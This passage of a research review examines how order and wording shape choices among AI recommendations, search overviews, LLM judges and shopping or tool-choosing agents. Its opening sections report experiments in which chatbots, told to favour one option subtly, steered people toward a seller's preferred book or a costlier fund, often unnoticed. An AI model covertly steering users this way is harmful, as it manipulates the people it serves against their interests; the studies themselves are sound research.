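A rough estimate is possible if we assume that persuasion multiplies a book's appeal by the same amount wherever it appears. Give an ordinary book a weight of 1. A neutral book in first place then has a weight of 26.8/18.3, or about 1.46. In the persuasion condition, the other four books averaged 9.7% each, so the promoted book in first place had a weight of 61.2/9.7, or about 6.31. Dividing 6.31 by 1.46 gives a weight of 4.31 for persuasion alone. If the model promoted the book in third place instead, its expected share would be:

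4.31 / (4.31 + 1.46 + 3) = 49%

The real figure would be lower if few users swiped as far as the third card, but it could be higher if the model's enthusiastic wording led users to look for that card.

An earlier experiment suggests that an assistant can persuade people even when the option it favours isn't always listed first. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in Britain to choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants first had up to ten minutes to chat with an assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to favour one book subtly and without lying, and varied which one. They also randomised the order in which the two titles appeared.

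In Werner and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants choosing a given book was 36 percentage points higher when the assistant favoured that book than when it favoured the other one. This isn't directly comparable to the 34.4 points in the e-book experiment, which compared promotion with neutral descriptions. If steering worked equally well in both directions, Werner and colleagues' assistant shifted the share only about 18 points from a neutral starting point.

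About 39% of participants didn't notice the steering, even though the instructions said that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering also worked on those who noticed it, though apparently somewhat less well.

Randomising the titles balanced their order outside the conversation, but the assistant could still mention the favoured book first. It did mention that book more often, about 15 times per conversation compared with nine for the other. Follow-up questions did not always restore the balance. In one conversation that Werner and colleagues reproduce, a user asks about the other book. The assistant describes it, notes that its loose ends might be frustrating, and then recommends the favoured book again. An assistant can keep returning to an option in a long exchange, so the option's place in the first reply may not matter much.

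### Ordinary assistants and costlier choices

In both experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. The results therefore show the effect wording can have when a seller uses it deliberately, which may be much larger than its effect in everyday recommendations.

Iannelli and Ai's panel offers some evidence about ordinary conversations. They used a small language model to classify each mention of a brand as a recommendation, a neutral mention or a caution. Among people with no recent contact with the brand, a recommendation raised later Google searches for it by 4.3 percentage points and a neutral mention by 1.8. Visits to the brand's website rose by 2.4 points after a recommendation and 1.1 after a neutral mention.

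The order of the brands made little difference. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the brand an answer mentioned first, 2.0 for the second, and 2.5 for those mentioned third or later. Iannelli and Ai conclude that being named matters, wherever in the answer the brand appears.

The panel data don't support such a firm conclusion. The figures for order mix recommendations with passing references to products that people already used, such as a Netflix download, which could hide an advantage for the first recommendation. The order also wasn't randomized. The comparison between recommendations and neutral mentions has a similar weakness, because people who ask what to buy are more likely both to receive a recommendation and to look for products afterwards.

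Another objection to the book experiments is that a poor choice cost very little. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a chatbot could lead people to an option that was demonstrably worse. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same fictional index. One fund charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. If *x* is the amount invested each time, the payouts are proportional to:

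(*x* − 2) × 0.91 for the first fund

(*x* − 6) × 0.97 for the second fund

The first fund is better for amounts up to 66 units, and the second is better from 67 units up. Market movements multiply both payouts equally, so they don't change which fund is better.

| Advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
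| Person without financial training, paid commission | 80% | 49% |

The table shows the share of people who chose the better fund. Without advice, 64% did, so the real difference between the funds moved choices only 14 points from an even split. Changing which fund the chatbot promoted moved them by 53 points. Telling people that the bank might profit from their choice made no significant difference.

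Participants were paid according to how their investment performed, but choosing the worse fund cost them little. For someone who invested the maximum of 100 units each time, the two formulas give 89.18 and 91.18, so the better fund paid only about 2% more. With average growth in the index, choosing the worse one cost about six pence. At any amount participants could invest, the average cost was below nine pence. The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people to choose the worse option when the difference is hard to calculate. It does not show whether a chatbot could do so as easily with someone's pension.

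### Moving text within a reply

The e-book experiment also does not show how position matters when recommendations appear in prose. Its carousel put each book on a separate card, much like a short list of search results. When a paragraph mentions five books, readers may take in all five names at a glance or lose interest after the second.

No published experiment appears to have reordered the options in an otherwise identical chat reply and recorded which one people chose. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) varies both praise and list position, but in that study language models, not people, choose among tools.

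The closest test with people is *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which varied the position of an advertisement in 258 chatbot conversations. It kept each answer fixed and inserted the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, allowing small changes to the advertisement's wording so that it read naturally in each place. Annotators then compared two versions at a time.

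Ai and colleagues converted these comparisons into scores using a Bradley–Terry model extended to allow ties. The four scores for each question add up to 1, so each place would score 0.25 if people had no preference. The first three columns are for advertisements without a label.

| Place of the advertisement | Easier to notice | More likely to click | Preferred overall | Preferred overall, with a "Sponsored" label |
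|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The opening was by far the most noticeable place for the unlabelled advertisement and also the least popular. Dividing one place's score by the sum of both places' scores estimates how often annotators would choose it over the other, leaving ties aside. By this estimate, they would find the advertisement easier to notice at the start than at the end about 86% of the time, but would prefer having it late in the answer rather than at the start about 73% of the time.

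When annotators were asked which advertisement they would click if they had to click one, they favoured both ends over the middle, as in the experiments with restaurant menus. But these were stated intentions, and the choice was forced. The annotators also saw two versions side by side and knew the questions were about the advertisement, whereas an ordinary user sees one version and may be thinking about something else.

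People's dislike of advertisements placed first probably wouldn't extend to real recommendations. An advertisement before the answer delays what the user asked for, while the first vacuum cleaner recommended is part of the answer. The finding about attention is more likely to apply, because a reader who starts at the top will see the first option whatever it is.

A direct test could use the reply about vacuum cleaners. The researchers would give each machine a self-contained description of the same length and write one sentence of endorsement that could follow any of them. Three machines can appear in six orders, and the endorsement can go to any one of them or to none, which makes 24 versions. Each participant would see one version and choose a machine to keep. If the endorsed machine were chosen equally often in every place, the endorsement would be driving the choices. If people mostly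 took whichever machine came first, even when the reply endorsed another, place would matter more than wording.

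## AI search answers: what readers look at, click and believe

A chatbot can reply with a written answer instead of a ranked list, but a search engine can show both on one page. An AI search answer is text that a language model writes from retrieved web pages, usually with links to some of them. The best-studied kind is Google's AI Overview, which was introduced in 2024 and usually appears above the ordinary results.

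Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that the median overview was 67 words long and that 88% of overviews cited at least three sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a desktop browser shows up to three sources beside the text, with a button that lists the rest. A phone may show none until the reader expands the answer.

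Position can therefore matter in two ways. The overview appears where the top result used to be, so it may draw attention and clicks away from the results below. It also lists its sources, and their order may affect which ones people open. Researchers have learned a good deal about how overviews affect the results below, but almost nothing about how the order of the sources affects readers.

### Clicks with and without a summary

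Pew Research Center analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The click rates are probably too low. Pew ran each search again in April and counted a click if the next page a person had visited matched a link in the new results. If Google had changed the results since March, Pew could have mistaken a real click for a visit to an unrelated site.

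A bigger problem is that Google shows summaries much more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, they appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those of ten words or more. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found them for 94.6% of queries in a set of requests for simple explanations, but only 17.4% in a set of Amazon shopping queries. Someone who types a shop's name wants to visit its website, while someone who asks for a date may find it in a snippet and leave.

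An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people click a result in 20% of searches for a particular website and 5% of searches for a fact, whether or not they see a summary. Suppose also that the two kinds of search are equally common, and that Google adds summaries to 10% of the website searches and 60% of the fact searches. People would then click in about 7% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. This gap is close to the one Pew found, even though the summaries had no effect on clicking in this example.

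Chapekis and colleagues at Pew reanalysed the data with a model that adjusts for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap in clicks remained. By their published coefficients, when a summary appears, the odds of a click are roughly half as high for a very short keyword search, but only about a fifth lower for a ten-word question. The second figure is imprecise, but it suggests that the gap is smaller for the searches most likely to produce a summary. Chapekis and colleagues say that they cannot establish cause from their data, and the wording of a search is only a rough guide to what the person wanted.

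Newer logs have similar problems. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 5.47 million queries and reports that click rates on queries with overviews rose by 85% in two months in early 2026, after a long decline. But the marketing agency classified queries in every month by whether they had an overview in the latest snapshot, so some of the recovery could come from changes in which queries had overviews.

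### Hiding the summary at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure.

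| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, where Google offered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google offered no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Google's AI overviews reduced clicks by 38%. That figure includes visits through the overview's own links, so those links did not make up for the loss. The groups hardly differed when Google offered no overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

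Agarwal and Sen later revised the estimate to 39.8%, as they explain in a ProMarket article. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, they also swapped the groups after two weeks, and the difference in clicks reversed. The losses came mainly from informational searches. In the revised results, about 18% of visits in both groups ended within ten seconds, which does not support Google's argument that overviews mostly remove visits in which people leave a site almost at once.

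People did not seem to get a better search in return for these lost visits. Those who saw overviews and those who did not gave similar ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the overview's position from that of its content, because hiding the overview both removes an answer and moves every result up the page. People might click less when the overview appears because they have found what they wanted to know in it, or because it pushes the results out of view.

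Agarwal and Sen found that Google's AI overview cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when it appeared at the top, as it did in more than 80% of cases. When it appeared lower down, people clicked about equally often with and without it, 0.68 and 0.69 times per search. The difference suggests a strong position effect but doesn't establish one, because Google chose the positions. The two sets of searches may not have been very different, since they drew fairly similar numbers of clicks when the overviews were hidden. But Google could still have placed an overview lower when it answered the question less well, and Agarwal and Sen rightly say that only random placement would show whether position caused the difference.

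The order of the ordinary results still influenced clicks when an overview appeared above them. Clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the first result, from 0.09 to 0.04 for the second, and from 0.05 to 0.02 for the third. Each result lost roughly half its clicks or slightly more, but the first still received about three times as many as the second.

A third group had to use Google's AI Mode, a chat interface that replaces the usual results page. They clicked through to other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. However, each AI Mode "search" included any follow-up questions. Many people in this group removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained may not be typical.

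UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website. AI summaries cannot account for all of the 68%, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment about half of the searches for which Google offered no AI overview also ended that way.

### How people read the page

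In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 36 people in Melbourne as they did ten search tasks on imitation Google pages. Each page had an AI overview at the top and ten ordinary results below. Participants spent an average of 27.3 seconds looking at the overview and 14.8 seconds looking at the ten results combined, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words.

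Readers looked at the overview for 170 milliseconds per word, the first result for 100, the second for 70 and the third for 55. The usual decline down the list of results remained, but it began below the overview. The first result received 9% of viewing time. In an earlier experiment that Allawati and colleagues use for comparison, the first result received 31% on a plain page of results and 20% below a single direct answer. The two experiments used different people and pages, so the comparison is rough.

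When people needed to find a simple fact, they looked at the overview for 32.9 seconds and the results for 13.5. When they needed to understand a topic, they looked at the overview for 25.9 seconds and the results for 18.5, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Allawati and colleagues suspect that people read the overview because it interested them, and not only because it came first. They point to an earlier study in which advertisements above the results attracted less attention than the first result, which is a good reason to doubt that the top place guarantees attention. But their own experiment always put the overview at the top, so it can't show how much people would have read if the overview had been further down.

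Order may also matter within the answer. PPC Land (2025) describes a study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk, who watched 70 people do eight search tasks and found that most read only the top third of the overview. A caveat in the last sentence and its source may therefore go unread. The study did not rearrange the sentences, so readers may also have stopped because they had already found what they needed.

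### The order of cited sources

None of these studies reports how looks or clicks vary with a source's position among the citations. Allawati and colleagues left the source links out of their pages because of problems with the eye-tracking equipment. Pew combined clicks on the first three sources into a single figure.

Clicks this rare also make the question hard to study. If people open a source in 1% of cases, the 12,593 searches with summaries in Pew's data would produce only about 126 such clicks. If three sources split those clicks equally, each source's share would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Agarwal and Sen's data also contain few of these clicks; they write in ProMarket that links inside overviews produced about 8% of all clicks.

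A search company could test this much more easily by shuffling the sources shown beside the answer and leaving the text unchanged. At Pew's rate, a million overviews would produce about 10,000 clicks on sources, enough to reduce the margin of error to about one point.

Links inside the text are harder to move because each one supports a particular statement. Swapping two links could attach each page to a claim it doesn't support. Moving the sentences along with their links would also change the order of the answer. An inline source may get more clicks because of its position, the claim it supports or the website's name.

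Even in ordinary use, the same query can produce different sources each time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeatedly sent the same sets of queries to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini, sometimes only ten minutes apart, and found that the cited websites varied substantially. Researchers have used similar chance variation in click logs to compare the same search result in different positions. With AI answers, this comparison would isolate the effect of position less well, because the text of the answer usually changes too.

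A citation's value to a website also depends on how high the site already ranked in search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) discusses a finding that overviews increased engagement with Reddit, in contrast to the paper's own results for Wikipedia. Overviews cite both sites often, but Wikipedia often ranks near the top for many searches and Reddit seldom does, so Wikipedia has more clicks to lose when an overview takes the top spot.

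### Links as a reason to trust

People rarely open the sources, but seeing them can still affect trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this with a large experiment that varied how AI-written answers looked. Some participants saw a plain answer and knew that AI had written it. Others saw an answer with clickable links, or with colours marking more and less certain statements. Another group saw AI-written answers formatted like Google's ordinary answer boxes and was told that AI had not written them.

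People trusted the answers less when they knew AI had written them. Adding links raised trust, even when the links were wrong, while marking uncertainty lowered it. None of these changes affected the answer's position on the page. The comparison with the ordinary answer box changed both the format and the stated author, so it can't show which mattered more.

Readers in this experiment seem to have taken links as a sign of reliability without needing to follow them, much as people may take a high rank as a sign of quality. That is reasonable only if the links usually support the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the overviews it examined. A reader who never opens a source cannot easily tell which claims those are.

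People also disagree about whether to trust the AI overview or the ordinary results more. Of the 33 participants who answered Allawati and colleagues' questions about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 trusted the overview more. The numbers were reversed for usefulness. Several participants complained that the overview gave no sources, but the researchers had removed them.

### Answers that change opinions

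Trusting an answer is different from being persuaded by it. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, Epstein and colleagues tested whether single answers about candidates in the 2010 Australian election could persuade people. As described earlier, adding a biased answer box to already biased search results made little further difference. When people put questions to a simulated voice assistant, one biased answer produced a vote manipulation power of more than 40%, and several produced more than 65%. As in the experiments with search results, the share of all participants who switched was about half those figures.

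The voice experiment varied which candidate the answer favoured, so it tested the answer's content, not its position. Listeners also had no list of results to consult, so the large effect may have come from hearing only one side. The experiment doesn't show that speech is more persuasive than the same words on a screen.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, varied both the position and the content of AI summaries. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

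The table shows roughly how much each summary changed attitudes, compared with a page without a summary. The figures come from the published comparisons, on the assumption that the top and middle groups were about the same size.

| Place of the summary | Stressing benefits | Stressing harms | Gap between the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +0.45 | −0.53 | about 1.0 |
| Middle | +0.30 | −0.27 | about 0.6 |

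Moving a summary from the middle to the top strengthened its effect by about 0.2 points on average. Replacing it with one that took the opposite side changed attitudes by nearly 0.8 points. Content therefore had about four times the effect of position, although two opposing summaries differ far more than two ordinary answers to the same question would.

The summary's position had a clear effect only on attitudes. It had no statistically significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Xu and colleagues expected the top summary to act as an anchor, influencing how people interpreted whatever they read next. A simpler possibility is that some participants never read a summary halfway down the page.

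Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, removed that possibility by showing people everything in a fixed sequence. Their 278 participants read sellers' descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and rated each one. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews, rated the product again, and finally saw the other. The researchers randomised which came first and used positive and negative versions of the summaries.

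The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had moved their opinions more.

Compared with the experiments on biased search results, this is better evidence that order can change judgement when people have seen the same material. The design may exaggerate the effect, because someone who has just rated a product may be reluctant to change the rating a minute later. A shopper who reads a summary and scrolls on has no earlier rating to stick to, but may also never reach the reviews, which were the only thing in the experiment that could overturn a first impression.

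## Language models that read the list for the user

When someone asks an AI assistant to find a coffee machine, the assistant may search a shop's catalogue, read ten listings and recommend one. The order in which it reads the listings can affect which machine it recommends. A shopper on a search page can scroll down to see other machines, but the person who asked the assistant sees only the one it picked and may not know there was a list.

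A language model receives the whole list, so it doesn't miss items below the bottom of the screen. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* attributes position effects in these models to two components that nearly all leading models share. One is causal attention, where the model processes each word using only the words before it. The first listing can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The other is position embedding, which encodes where each word stands in the text. Swapping two listings changes what the model computes for both, even if their wording stays the same.

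### Swapping two answers in front of a judge

Researchers have studied position effects most closely in language-model judges, which compare or score outputs in place of people. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024), an early study, showed that when ChatGPT was the judge, changing the order of the answers was enough to make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

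The usual check is a swap test, in which the judge compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used three measures:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.
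- Preference fairness is the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first answer, to +1, when it always picks the last.

For two answers, the published formula for preference fairness simplifies to the share of pairs in which the judge favoured the last position minus the share in which it favoured the first. This is the position effect as defined for people who see the same two completions twice, but with the opposite sign.

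Repetition stability matters because a judge that guesses, like a human rater who guesses, also gives inconsistent verdicts. Shi and colleagues had 15 judges compare answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline model on 80 questions. They also gave four of the judges sets of three answers, rotated so that each answer appeared once in each position.

| Judge | Consistency, two answers | Direction, two answers | Consistency, three answers |
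|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 1 point towards the last | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 12 points towards the first | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 6 points towards the last | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 23 points towards the last | 55% |

All four had a repetition stability of at least 96%, so random variation explains little of their inconsistency. GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order in 24% of pairs. Given its 12-point lean towards the first place, it favoured whichever answer came first in about 18% of pairs and whichever came last in about 6%. Consistency is harder with three answers, partly because three verdicts have to agree instead of two.

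The direction also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely leaned either way on these questions, but it leaned 22 points towards the last answer on a set of software development tasks. A company therefore can't measure a judge's lean on one task and subtract it from the results on every other task.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality. This relationship is plausible, but their measure of quality exaggerates it. They estimated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge is inconsistent on 40% of pairs, a model can win at most the other 60% and get half credit for the ties. Its score can't exceed 80%, which is 30 percentage points above an even split, however good its answers are. Low consistency therefore makes the quality gap look small. A fairer test would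 measure quality independently of the judge.

LechMazur (2026) tested newer models in a benchmark posted on X in April. The models judged two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the cases where it made a clear choice both times. A judge guessing at random would do so in 50%, so much of this could be indecision. GPT-5.4 reversed its choice in 66% of cases, which guessing does not explain. Averaged over the models, judges picked the first story 63% of the time, a position effect of 26 points. Many also scored the first story higher, by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, although Mistral Large 3 favored the second.

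The benchmark let judges decline to choose. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest reversal rate, 20%, but it reached a clear verdict in only 55% of cases. Declining to choose may be right when two stories are almost the same. A company can get a similar result by running every comparison in both orders and treating reversals as ties, but this doubles the cost.

### Choosing a hotel, a product or a tool

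In a set of experiments on recommendations, researchers controlled how the options differed, so they did not have to estimate quality from a model's verdicts. This let them compare the effects of position and content directly.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They randomised each hotel's place in the list, rating, price, number of reviews and other details, and collected 3,024 choices from each model. Random choice would have given each hotel a 20% chance of being recommended. On average, a guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised that chance by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. Moving a hotel from first to second place lowered it by 2.1 points, and moving it to fifth place lowered it by 3.7.

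These averages describe hardly any of the models. Most showed almost no position effect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Across all 12 models, a hotel outside first place lost 2.9 points on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for about 2.2 of those points, so the other 11 models must average less than one point. Baig and colleagues calculate that first place is worth about $12 a night to a hotel, but it would be worth much less with most of the models and far more with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

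A traveller using that model would have had trouble noticing the problem. The models gave a reason for each choice, but no more than 0.7% of the reasons mentioned the hotel's place in the list. Asking again wouldn't have helped unless the traveller changed the order of the list, because eight of the 11 models that Baig and colleagues retested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked the same hotel every time they saw the same list.

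A strong position effect can sometimes cost little, as studies of shopping agents, which choose products for a user, show. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, then added a selling phrase to one product and raised its price in steps. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, a position effect of about 13 points. When the selling phrase was weak, it chose the first product about 65% of the time, an effect of 30 points.

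Buecheler and colleagues also ran trials without selling phrases, in which the two products differed only in price. When the prices were also equal, every model chose the first product almost every time. They then measured how much more the first product could cost before a model chose it only half the time. For the models that responded to price, this premium was at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a pair of $130 headphones. It was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which barely responded to price.

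These models all seem equally biased when prices are equal, but the harm to the user differs greatly. A model that picks the first of two identical products but switches to save $4 does the user almost no harm, while one that pays 80% more for the first product ignores a price difference the user cares about. Sellers have more reason than users to object to even the mild bias, because a product that is always listed second loses every sale to an identical product listed first at the same price.

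### Position effects that reverse

AI agents also choose among software tools, such as weather services, by reading listings written by the tools' providers. In *Advertising to Agents*, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, picked the first of two identical listings 72 percentage points more often than the second. Developers choosing between stacked code suggestions showed a position effect of the same size, but probably for different reasons, since the models didn't have to press an extra key.

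In an earlier, exploratory set of trials with more models, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models mostly picked the first tool when given two neutral listings, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time. A provider that paid for first place would therefore gain customers from some agents and lose them from others.

The effect also varied within one model, depending on how the two tools differed. The table shows how much more often GPT-5.4 nano picked the first tool than the second in each case.

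| Difference between the tools | Advantage of first place |
|---|---|
| None, identical listings | 72 points |
| Different but equivalent listings, no praise | 47 points |
| Only one covers the region or language needed | 0 points |
| The one with praise has a numeric limit too small for the task | −71 points |

The third row is the clearest evidence that content can remove a position effect. When one tool could not do the job because it covered the wrong region or language, nano always picked the other, wherever it appeared in the list.

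The last row is harder to explain. One tool was described in sales language but could not do the job (for example, it could not send emails to enough recipients), while the other could. Nano picked the capable tool only about half the time, mostly when it came second. The sales language may have made the choice close for the model, even though the right answer was clear. That would explain why position mattered, but not why the preference switched to second place. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales language reduced the preference for second place from 71 points to 20 and raised the share of correct choices from 49% to 88%.

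Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found another kind of reversal when they asked three older models to choose between CVs and between wall colours for a child's room, grouping the options by quality. The models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were weak. The switching point varied by model. With three options, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one, and GPT-4o mini always did so for one group of colours.

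### Breaking ties or overriding preferences

If a model must choose but has no preference, picking the first item is as reasonable as any other rule. The order does more harm when it hides a preference the model would otherwise show.

Yin and colleagues separated these cases using temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time. At higher temperatures, its responses vary, and how often each one appears can reveal a slight preference.

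They illustrate the idea with two options worth 5.0 and 5.1 to a model that adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At zero temperature, the first option always wins, since 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5.0, so the model appears indifferent between the two. With a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first option's value, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its overall win rate is 62.5%, which reveals the model's preference for it.

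The real models behaved similarly. At zero temperature, each model chose colours from the same position at least 98% of the time in every quality group. At a temperature of 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality group showed a significant preference for one colour. With one pair of CVs, a model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other. At zero temperature, the order of the files could have led an employer to reject the applicant the model rated stronger.

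These hidden preferences were still small, which agrees with the results for products and tools. A clear difference in price or capability usually outweighs position, but a slight difference in quality may not. For an important choice, Yin and colleagues suggest asking the model many times at a higher temperature, with the options in every order. Repeating the question at zero temperature in a single order would produce the same answer each time.

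### The order of retrieved pages

An assistant that answers from web pages must first find them, and position can matter at this stage too. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* tested how well search models find passages whose relevant information comes late. Two common kinds of neural search model performed 15.6% worse on average, while keyword search and models that read the question and passage together were less affected. A page with the answer in its last paragraph may therefore never reach the language model.

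*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known finding on how language models read long inputs, which is that they made less use of information in the middle than of information near the start or end. The pattern resembles the serial-position curve in human memory. But the finding is now a poor guide to how an assistant treats a handful of search results, since two studies from 2025 found that position matters less in realistic collections of retrieved pages than in artificial tests.

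*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested whether the order of search results affects which sources an answer cites. An agent based on GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web, with five results per search. It cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place.

As with click logs, this 42-percentage-point gap reflects both position and quality. To separate the two, Selvam and Ghosh chose pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, so the agent could reasonably have cited either. They then restored the saved conversation, swapped the two pages, changing nothing else, and had the model write the final answer again.

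| Comparison | Effect of the higher place on being cited |
|---|---|
| First against fifth place, original order | 42.3 points |
| Swapped pages, 113 pairs | 7.9 points (1.1 to 14.9) |
| Swapped pages, 56 further pairs | 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The first swap experiment suggested a small effect, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the second experiment found none. Most swaps moved a page by fewer than four places, so the figures in the table are not directly comparable. In the first experiment, the ten pairs that swapped first and fifth place showed an effect of 30 points, but nine such pairs in the second showed almost none, so the 30-point effect may well be due to chance. The original gap most likely arose because the top pages were mostly better or more relevant.

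Rewriting a page had a clearer effect than moving it. Selvam and Ghosh made two versions of one page in each pair, with the same facts in continuous prose or under headings and in lists. As with the e-book descriptions, presentation made a difference: the structured version received about half a citation more per answer, up from an average of roughly three. The competing page lost no citations, and the model was not clearly more likely to cite the structured page at least once.

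These results come from one model and one search provider. Selvam and Ghosh contrast them with a study by Vishwakarma and colleagues, who gave six models two constructed documents and found that position and relevance largely determined which document an answer cited first. A model can cite a page first without citing it more often. The difference matters because readers may stop before they reach the later citations.

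A publisher can't learn much about its position from a single answer. When the model wrote an answer again from the same material, whether it cited a given page changed in 15% of cases.

### How models compare with people

The most direct comparison between people and models on long lists comes from a music experiment run on both. Hashemi and colleagues adapted the Music Lab design for 13 language models. They gave each simulated listener an age, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The listener saw the titles of 48 newly created songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original, an independent group saw the titles in random order without counts.

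Most models in that group picked titles about equally often from every place in the list. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini picked modestly more often from the top. The people in the original experiment favoured the top much more strongly, probably because few of them wanted to consider all 48 songs.

However, the models were much more susceptible to popularity than people were. When Hashemi and colleagues showed how often earlier listeners had recommended each song but kept the order random, the models' recommendations shifted from their independent choices about nine times as far, on average, as people's downloads had. Position could not have caused this, because each listener saw a different order. When the list ran from most to least recommended, the shift was about four times as large as in people.

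Early choices also had a more lasting influence among the models than among people. With counts in random order, the correlation between the first 30 listeners' choices and those of later listeners was between 0.76 and 0.98 for the models and 0.32 for people. In the original experiment, good songs tended to recover over time. Among the models, this happened in only some worlds, and with the sorted list the average change was close to zero. Models designed to reason before answering followed the crowd less than the others, but they did not reliably correct early mistakes.

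Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison with people as rough. The models read lyrics instead of hearing music, and they had to pick exactly four songs, while people could stop after one. A person who had to choose four songs might look further down the list.

Even so, the shopping experiment suggests that popularity can outweigh position. Buecheler and colleagues found that describing a product as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers led GPT-4o to accept a price almost 13% higher, while listing it first raised the accepted price by at most 3.2%. Shuffling a list before a model reads it would remove the advantage of the top position but not the effect of any sales figures in the listings. A developer could remove that effect too by hiding the figures, but they can be useful information.

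The song results seem to conflict with PRISM-X, where GPT-4o rated conversations in place of people and favoured the first of four far more than people did. The choice of model can't easily explain the difference, since GPT-4o was also one of the 13 models in the song experiment and did not stand out there for favouring the top of the list.

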